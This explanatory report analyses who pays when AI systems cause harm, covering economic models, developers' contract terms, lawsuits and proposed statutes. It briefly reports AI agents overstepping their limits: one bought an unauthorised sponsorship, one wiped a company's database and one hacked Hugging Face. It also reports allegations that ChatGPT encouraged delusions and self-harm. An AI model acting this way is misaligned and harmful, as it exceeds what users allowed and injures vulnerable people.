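
In the testing example, strict liability rightly stopped a release that earned the developer 4 and cost society 5. If the release also brought outsiders benefits worth 3 that the developer could not charge for, society would gain 2 from it. The developer would still hold it back under strict liability, but would go ahead under negligence.

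Excusing the developer from all liability would be a poor remedy, because the developer would then skip the test. The external benefit is a reason to release the model, but not to skip testing it. A subsidy of more than 1 for the release would solve both problems, since the developer would still have to pay for accidents.

Some evidence suggests that liability can discourage innovation. Gans cites a 2022 study in which Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Some of the abandoned implants might have done more harm than good, so fewer patents don't necessarily mean a loss to society, but a drop that large could easily include useful implants.

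The models of the best policy for the public leave out this problem. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that companies keep everything they produce as profit, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer charges users the full value they get from the system. So neither model can show how, when developers don't capture all of AI's benefits, a tax or liability rule based on harm could slow AI too much.

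How much outsiders' benefits matter in a race depends on whether a disaster would destroy them. Suppose outsiders in the short race lose ten times a careful developer's earnings in a disaster, but also gain nine times what the developers earn. If a disaster wipes out those gains, care is better for developers and outsiders combined once the risk exceeds 0.20. That threshold is higher than the 0.043 without the gains, but lower than the 0.33 when only developers count. If outsiders keep their gains after a disaster, the threshold rises to 0.43, and a safety rule would do harm over a wider range of risks than Han and colleagues found.

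Gan's catastrophe is closer to the case in which the benefits disappear. If outsiders' gains arrive with the new AI and a catastrophe would destroy those gains, delay postpones more value but also protects more, so the hurdle for the common rule stays at 0.25% a month. If waiting harmed outsiders more than developers, as it would patients who might die before a treatment arrived, outsiders would have a reason to want a faster race than the developers' own rule allows.

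## What happens when customers carry the cost?

Unlike outsiders, customers have a contract with the developer, and it usually settles in advance who pays if the AI fails. Under leading developers' standard terms, customers bear most of the loss. Whether this makes AI less safe depends on how much extra customers will pay for a safer model and how much of that money reaches the developer.

### What the standard terms cover

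Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its models or build products on them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and limits its liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". It also excludes liability for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. A business that lost its database while using Claude under these terms, as PocketOS did through Cursor, could probably recover little from Anthropic.

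OpenAI set the same 12-month cap in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found the cap still in place in the January 2026 version.

In the earlier example, a $3 million test cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. If the customer paid $12 million in fees over the past year, the cap limits the developer's expected liability to $240,000 without the test and $60,000 with it. The test saves the developer at most $180,000 in expected damages, so the developer will run it only if customers pay more for a tested model.

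Consumers get less protection than businesses:

| | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, consumer | OpenAI, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the developer will pay | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| Does the developer cover copyright claims? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claims or losses the customer must cover | Claims over its inputs or forbidden uses | Claims over its applications, its content or forbidden uses | Almost any loss related to its use | Claims related to its use, if it is an organisation |

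Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and $240 under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). OpenAI's users also accept the model's output at their "sole risk". These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and users who say chatbots injured them have sued anyway.

This division also applies to AI agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) made users "responsible for actions" that agents take. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them.

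### Promises to pay other people's claims

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Developers mainly offer indemnities for claims over copyright and other intellectual property. If someone sues a business customer claiming that Claude's output infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment. This indemnity also covers claims about Anthropic's training data and is not subject to the 12-month cap.

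By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock had made similar promises, though generally not to users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud now covers the generally available versions of models including Gemini and the video generator Veo.

Customers can hardly judge copyright risk, because they cannot inspect the training data. The indemnity leaves this risk with the developer, which chose the data. Customers must still take some care, since OpenAI withdraws its indemnity from those who switch off its filters or safety features, or who should have known the output was infringing.

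In return, customers promise to cover some of the AI company's losses. If an outsider sues OpenAI over a medical app built on its model, OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires the app's maker to cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees. As written, the clause has no exception for faults in the model itself, and the agreement's cap on liability does not apply. The app's maker may also be uninsured, because some business policies exclude AI losses. The indemnity that Anthropic requires from business customers is narrower. It covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules, and does not mention the customer's products.

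### Why competing customers pay for safety

In Tsoy's model of travel agencies with AI chatbots, which excludes catastrophic risks, one developer supplies several competing agencies, and the agencies bear the accident costs. The decisions come in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates a fee with each agency separately.
3. Each agency chooses how much more safety training to do with its own data.
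4. The agencies compete for travellers.

An agency's cost per booking, before the fee, is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

*n* is the amount of safety data the developer uses, and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's data because that data is less relevant to the agency's work. No amount of training reduces the cost *a*. The parameter *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly they fall.

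Each agency has a target level of safety and adds enough training to reach it. If the developer does less, the agencies do more, and the finished chatbots are equally safe. The developer's choice affects the chatbots' final safety only if it exceeds the agencies' target.

Competition raises that target. Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, whenever one agency gains $7 from lower accident costs, its four rivals lose a total of $4 because it takes some of their business. The industry gains only $3, but the agency bases its decision on its own $7 gain. If doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident costs, each agency aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

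Whether this is too much for society depends on how similar the agencies' services are. Here, travellers gain another $4.50 from lower prices, so the total gain is $7.50 and the agencies do slightly too little. If their services were more alike (0.8 on the same scale), the total gain would be about $5.90 for every $7 an agency gained, and the agencies would do too much.

These totals leave out the uncompensated harm that accidents do to travellers. Counting it usually justifies more safety, but not always. A safer chatbot lowers the agencies' costs and so attracts more bookings. If training cannot prevent most of the harm, the extra bookings can cause more harm than the training prevents.

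### Why the developer may do too little

Suppose the developer could spend $3 million on training that would save each of the five agencies $1 million. The agencies would save $5 million in total, so the training is worth doing. But they negotiate their fees after the developer has spent the money. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, each agency keeps half its saving and the developer collects only $2.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. Everyone would be better off if the agencies jointly paid the developer $3.5 million to do it, but each agency negotiates alone.

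The $2.5 million figure applies to a flat subscription. If the developer charges by the token (a small piece of text), it collects only about $2.1 million. A fee per token makes each booking more expensive, which reduces the agency's sales, so the agency will agree to pay less.

In this example, the developer's choice wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because each agency does the missing training itself. Safety can suffer if the developer's training has already replaced theirs. In that case, though, each agency would pay up to $7 for an improvement that brings the industry only $3, because it doesn't want to fall behind its rivals. With half the bargaining power, the developer collects $3.50 and does slightly more training than would maximise industry profit. It does too little if its share of the bargaining power is below three sevenths.

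Tsoy argues that if switching between developers is costly, adding rival developers would lower the fees but not change how much safety training anyone does. Without switching costs, competition would drive the developers' profits to zero.

### Why moving the bill may change only the fee

Tsoy extends the model by making the developer pay some of the accident costs that its customers used to bear. The developer raises its fee by the same amount, and safety and profits do not change.

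The testing example shows why. The AI is worth 20 to the customer, and expected accident costs are 8 without the test and 2 with it. Suppose the two sides split whatever is left after those costs equally, and all amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Who pays for accidents | Tested? | Fee | Customer keeps | Developer keeps, before paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | No | 6 | 6 | 6 |
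| Customer | Yes | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Developer | No | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Developer | Yes | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The test is worth 3 to the developer whether the developer or the customer pays for accidents. If it cost 4, the developer would skip it in both cases, although it prevents 6 in losses. Making the developer liable doesn't solve the bargaining problem, because the customer still gets half the benefit of a safer model through the fee.

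This result depends on several conditions, the first of which is that customers can see the risk. If they can't, the test is worth nothing to a developer whose customers bear the cost of accidents, but the full 6 to one that bears the cost itself. Liability would make the developer run the test, unless its standard terms passed the loss back to the customer. Birhane (2026), who analysed the terms of six generative AI services for consumers in the European Union, notes earlier findings that people do not understand such terms well, so many consumers may not know that they bear the loss.

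The fee also has to respond to the risk. Someone using a free chatbot has no fee to negotiate down. They can stop using it, but the developer then loses only what that user was worth to it, which may be far less than the harm.

The customer must also bear the harm. If outsiders with no legal claim suffer three quarters of it, the test saves the customer only 1.5, and the developer gets half of that, or 0.75. If the law made either company compensate the outsiders in full, the test would again be worth 3 to the developer. Which company had to pay would matter little, as long as it could afford to and the two could adjust the fee.

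Compensating outsiders is a new cost for the two companies, and Tsoy treats new costs differently from transfers between the companies. A new cost gives both companies more reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the product less profitable, so they sell less and gain less from each improvement. Safety rises if training can prevent most of the harm, but may fall if it can't.

A developer that pays for accidents needs some control over how the customer uses the model, because a customer that no longer bears the loss has less reason to be careful. Tsoy deals with this by having the two companies negotiate the customer's safety training together with the fee. In practice, developers might instead require human review, or they might refuse to pay when a customer has switched off the safety features, as OpenAI already does for copyright claims.

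### When a weak safety rule backfires

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety instead of changing who pays. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the level the agencies would reach anyway changes nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that such a rule can make the product less safe.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a developer improves an AI system's safety and performance, and then a specialist, such as a healthcare company, improves it further and sells it. The two companies split the revenue in fixed shares. The researchers compare the developer's work to a base camp from which the specialist climbs. If the law requires the specialist to reach a certain level of safety, the developer can do less safety work and leave more of it to the specialist.

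The following example keeps only the safety part of their model. Each point of safety brings in revenue of 20, which the two companies split equally, and adding *x* points costs *x*².

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Specialist must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| Developer must add 7 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 71 | 95 |
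| Developer must add 7, specialist must reach 14 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 91 | 91 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 5 points whatever level it starts from, because a sixth would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 5 and the developer's share of revenue would fall from 100 to 50, so the developer contributes to avoid that loss.

A minimum of 8 removes the threat, because the specialist must reach 8 by itself if the developer does nothing. The developer can therefore do nothing and still collect 80, and the product ends up 2 points less safe than it would be without the rule. In this example, only minimums between 7.5 and 10 lower safety. Below 7.5, the developer earns more by contributing as before, and above 10, the rule requires more safety than the companies would have provided.

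A rule that binds both companies can leave both better off. Each spends too little on its own because the other gets half the revenue from its work. If the law binds both, each can count on getting something back for its extra spending.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference partly to how the companies set the fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share of revenue is fixed, so it loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after doing its safety training. If the developer leaves more work to its customers, they have less to share and pay it less.

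The same example shows the effect of negotiating. Suppose the specialist keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a flat fee equal to half of what remains after the specialist's safety costs. The specialist now adds 10 points because it gets the full 20 in revenue from each point. If the developer adds 5 points, the product reaches 15, the fee is 100 and the developer keeps 75. If the developer adds nothing, the product reaches 10, the fee is 50 and the developer keeps 50. The minimum of 8 has no effect because the specialist would exceed it without the developer's help.

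The outcome also depends on how the cost of safety work grows. Tsoy assumes that each extra unit of safety data costs the same, so customers replace whatever the developer leaves out, up to their own target. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further point of safety costs more than the last, and the specialist makes up the shortfall only if a rule requires it to.

Real fees fall somewhere between the two. Anthropic can change its list prices with 30 days' notice and OpenAI with 14, so prices can respond to what customers will pay. But a list price does not adjust to one specialist's safety costs as a negotiated fee would. A weak rule that applies only to companies deploying AI is therefore most likely to backfire when those companies pay list prices and cannot easily switch developers.

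In both models, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the developer's own work does not make the finished product less safe, as long as the developer stays in the market. A standard strict enough to make the business unprofitable could drive the developer out.

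## Whom does the law make pay today?

People who have no contract with a developer depend on the law to make it pay, and the law can also override parts of a contract. Someone who is physically or psychologically injured has the best chance of making a developer pay. A business that loses money usually has to rely on its contract. An outsider has much the same rights as an injured user, but often has to show that the developer should be held responsible for what somebody else did with its model.

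### An injured user in an American court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* They allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict product liability.

To win in negligence, the parents must prove that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen. Under strict product liability, they must instead prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. California courts consider a design defective if it fails either of two tests: it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or its dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the parents show that the design caused the death, OpenAI has to prove that the benefits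 outweigh the dangers.

A developer whose design passes both of California's tests owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, unlike a company under strict liability in Shavell's model. In the testing example, the developer would therefore go ahead with the release that strict liability stopped.

Strict product liability also applies only to products. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend the rule to language models, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). One federal judge has moved towards doing so. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that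 the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

No jury decided whether the app caused the boy's death. The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed "in principle" to settle several other families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). A settlement can compensate a family, but other families can't cite it as a ruling that the developer was liable.

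Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI responded to the Raines by arguing that their son's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death. American courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a group of vulnerable people would suffer 20 serious injuries a year without a chatbot and 30 with it. The chatbot causes ten of the 30 injuries, so each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused theirs. On those figures alone, no victim wins, and the developer pays nothing for the ten injuries. If the total with the chatbot rose to 50, the chance would be 60%, and all 50 victims could win. Families who have the chat logs can offer stronger evidence than these averages, because the logs show what the chatbot told one particular person.

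In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and its co-counsel filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases. One of the four concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

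### When a state sues

A state can sue a developer without an injured person as plaintiff. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida's attorney general had done so in June, also naming Altman as a defendant and alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies.

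The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responded to these allegations by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The incidents in the complaints may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, although the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

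Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI for damages, civil penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Damages compensate a victim, so they rise with the harm. A civil penalty is a fine for breaking the law, and the money normally goes to the state. To win a civil penalty under a consumer protection law, a state usually has to prove that the company misled people, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

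Penalties and damages encourage different precautions, even when they cost the developer the same amount. Suppose a state can collect $10,000 for each person a company deceives. A false safety claim that deceived 40,000 people would cost the company $400 million even if nobody was harmed. If the claim deceived only one person, who died, the penalty would be $10,000. A company that feared only the penalty could protect itself by making fewer safety claims, without making the model safer.

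Companies can still end up paying large sums. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its social media platforms and promised stronger safety measures as part of the deal.

### An injured user in Europe

In the European Union, an injured user will soon have a clearer claim than in the United States. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It will cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model released before then stays under the old rules unless someone later modifies it substantially. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover software.

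An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and, for AI, any ability to keep learning after release. A developer remains responsible for defects it introduces through updates.

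Victims also get help with the evidence. If someone presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it, though the developer can try to prove otherwise. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes such presumptions as a response to the difficulty of proving claims over AI.

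Disclosure and presumptions could change what a developer does. In the testing example, a $3 million test saved a fully liable developer only $1.5 million if investigators could link one in four accidents to the developer. If disclosure and presumptions raised that share to three in four, the test would save $4.5 million and the developer would run it.

The directive leaves several gaps. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised. A developer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence could matter a great deal for new AI models, since even their makers do not fully understand how they work.

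The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. In one case, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave similar advice, its developer could argue that the error lay in the information, and the user could argue that it came from defective software. The directive does not settle which is right.

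### The directive that the EU dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. It would have helped businesses as well as individuals, and could have applied to harms that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination.

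In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew it in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed about dropping the proposal. Axel Voss, who was responsible for it there, called the decision a "strategic mistake". Kosma Złotowski, who was preparing another committee's opinion, had argued against adopting the proposal at that stage, according to Newswav's *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August*. Opponents of the proposal could point out that the new product liability rules had not yet taken effect, so nobody knew how large a gap they would leave. Supporters could answer that those rules were already known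 to exclude some losses.

Fault-based claims over AI now generally depend on each country's law (Baker McKenzie, 2026), so a victim may win in one member state and lose in another over the same conduct.

### A business customer

A business that loses money because of an AI failure has weaker rights. American courts generally refuse to let companies use negligence or product liability to recover purely financial losses from a supplier, on the theory that they could have bargained over the risk. PocketOS, whose database an AI agent wiped, could argue that the deleted data was property, but courts disagree about when lost data counts as property damage. If that argument failed, PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts.

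The EU's product liability directive would not help PocketOS either. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If a photographer's AI tool destroyed both family pictures and work for clients, the directive would cover only the loss of the family pictures.

Yet a business can owe other people money for what its AI does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law, AB 316, now rules out a similar defence. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that nobody who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend a lawsuit there simply by saying that the system acted autonomously.

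That leaves open how developers and customers should divide the cost. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange meetings or a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to buy a sponsorship. While he slept, it agreed to one costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay that, but eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend.

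Yao would have courts use the agent's logs to find where it left its assigned task. If a user controlled each step, the user would be responsible, unless the tool was defective. If the agent drifted from the task without checking with the user, responsibility would move towards the developer. This would give developers a reason to make agents ask before spending money, and users a reason to write clear instructions. It would work only if somebody keeps the logs and the victim can get them.

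The division matters less to an injured person in Europe if an AI model is a defective component of a larger product. Both the model's developer and the maker of the finished product can then be liable for the full loss. The victim can collect from either, and the two companies have to settle between themselves who bears the loss. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes the victim.

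### An outsider harmed by a user

People injured by a product can sue even if they weren't its customers. California has let bystanders bring product liability claims since 1969, and the EU directive protects any injured person. But when a user turns violent, the developer can argue that the user caused the harm. American courts generally hold a company responsible for someone else's crime only if the crime was foreseeable and the company had a duty to guard against it.

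Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, while her estate sued in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The two suits therefore involve the deaths of both a user and an outsider. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the federal case in favour of the state proceedings. He ruled on which court should hear the claims and did not decide who was to blame.

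Courts may decide such cases based on what the developer knew beforehand. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That defence is harder to make if the allegations about another shooting are true. In February 2026, an attacker killed people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province alleges that OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused.

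A 1976 California ruling requires psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The families would need a court to recognise a comparable duty for a chatbot company, which has far more users than a therapist has patients and no professional relationship with them. Supporters can reply that the company had already picked out this user. Opponents can warn that the duty would push developers to report many harmless people to the police. The duty could also discourage a company from looking for dangerous conversations, because finding one would make the company easier to sue.

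In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits brought by Tumbler Ridge victims and their families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers said the cases belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If OpenAI wins on that ground, the families can still sue in Canada, but under different rules on damages.

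An outsider can sometimes get protection before any injury. In April, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which traditionally applies to someone who hands a dangerous object, such as a car, to a person likely to misuse it. A judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account the day before she sued.

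Under the EU directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the developer of a defective product owes the victim. If a hacker exploits a security flaw in an AI system and injures someone, the developer can be liable for the whole loss. But the victim still has to show that the system was defective, and a model that is working as designed when it follows a criminal's instructions might not count.

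### An outsider harmed by the model itself

Sometimes no user intends any harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that Google showed people a false claim, in the AI summary above its search results, that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it wants at least $110 million in damages. It had no contract with Google that could have set who would bear this risk.

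A defamation claim in the United States requires a false statement of fact and at least some fault, usually negligence for a private person. Public figures have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is difficult when a model generates the words. Courts have reached different results at different stages:

- In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist did not believe it, and the court found neither negligence nor damages that he could recover.
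- In July 2026, Google failed to have the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck still has to prove his case.
- In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false claims in its AI summaries, Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, reported. Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

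The German court ruled on liability, while Starbuck has won only the right to continue suing. The EU's new directive would have helped little in either case because it does not cover damage to reputation.

AI agents can also break into outsiders' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, a federal appeals court ruled in a separate case that under the main American hacking law, it is a person who accesses a computer, not an AI agent. Mike Masnick observes on Techdirt's *negligence* page that it is difficult to decide which person. It might be the user who gave the instruction or someone at the company that built the agent.

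Foreseeability is a related problem in negligence law. No engineer could have predicted exactly how an agent would break in, so some legal scholars argue that courts should ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test may establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't divide the blame between developer and user.

### Statutes that fine and statutes that compensate

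Lawmakers can change this allocation, and the main American proposals do so in very different ways.

| Law or bill | Status | Who would pay | Who would receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer | Mainly the state, with damages also possible |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer, up to $1 million per violation | The state |
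| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The state |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | The developer, or sometimes the company deploying the AI | Injured people, and governments that sue |
| Federal RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025 | The professional who used the AI | The injured client |
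| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced in 2026 | Nobody, for some very large harms | Nobody |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and more for later violations. Supporters wanted developers to take precautions because a lawsuit after a disaster might come too late. Opponents feared that developers would stop sharing models openly because they couldn't control what others did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill targeted models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller ones used in dangerous settings.

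California then adopted SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. An injured person cannot sue under either law over a developer's failure to follow its framework, but can still bring an ordinary injury claim and might use that failure as evidence of negligence.

The fines are small compared with the cost of some precautions. Suppose a developer's published framework promises the $3 million test. Skipping it could bring a $1 million fine under SB 53, so a developer that expected no other costs would save $2 million by breaking the promise. It could also have left the test out of its framework. Supporters of these laws care less about the fines than about the information the laws force developers to reveal, which may help regulators, customers and courts. Critics in the industry say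 separate rules in each state add costs without making models safer.

European fines can be much larger. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. Those fines don't go to victims either.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for people harmed by AI systems. The bill would define AI systems as products, settling the question Judge Conway faced. A company that deployed the AI could also be liable, for example if it substantially modified the system. Durbin and Hawley argue that companies will design safer systems if they have to pay for defective ones. Opponents reply that developers cannot predict every use and might withhold valuable products.

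The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. Tsoy's model suggests that business customers who can judge the risk might pay a higher fee in return, so consumers would probably benefit more.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act takes the opposite approach. If a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used AI and made a mistake, the developer would be immune from civil suits, provided it had published certain information about the model and had not acted recklessly. The professional would remain responsible. Lummis argues that professionals should understand their tools and that developers should tell them enough to do so. That is reasonable when a careful doctor could notice the fault, but when only the developer could have found it, the bill would move the loss away from the company best able to prevent it.

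Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", which include at least $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A negligent developer that had published its reports could owe $900 million for an accident that destroyed $900 million of property, but nothing for one that destroyed $1.1 billion. The reports might prevent some disasters, but developers would no longer face damages for the largest harms they caused through negligence. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it focused on reducing serious risks while keeping the technology available, but Anthropic opposed it.

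Anthropic has drafted a federal AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Injured people will keep their state-law claims if the new wording overrides only state rules on safety reporting, but they could lose those claims if it also overrides state injury law, unless Congress gives them a federal claim.

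## Can liability work when the damage exceeds what the developer owns?

Even when a developer is fully liable, victims can collect only what it has. That is why the developer with $100 million skipped the test in the earlier example. Shavell (1986) worked out the other effects of this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

A company may also take up an activity that it would avoid if it bore the full risk. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and then spends too little on running it safely. The company also has little reason to buy insurance. If someone who owned $30,000 insured against $100,000 of liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

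The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. The $3 million test cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the test saves a developer 1.5% of what it owns on average, so only a developer with more than $200 million runs it. Under negligence, a developer that runs the test owes nothing if an accident still happens, so the test saves it the full 2%, and any developer with more than $150 million runs it.

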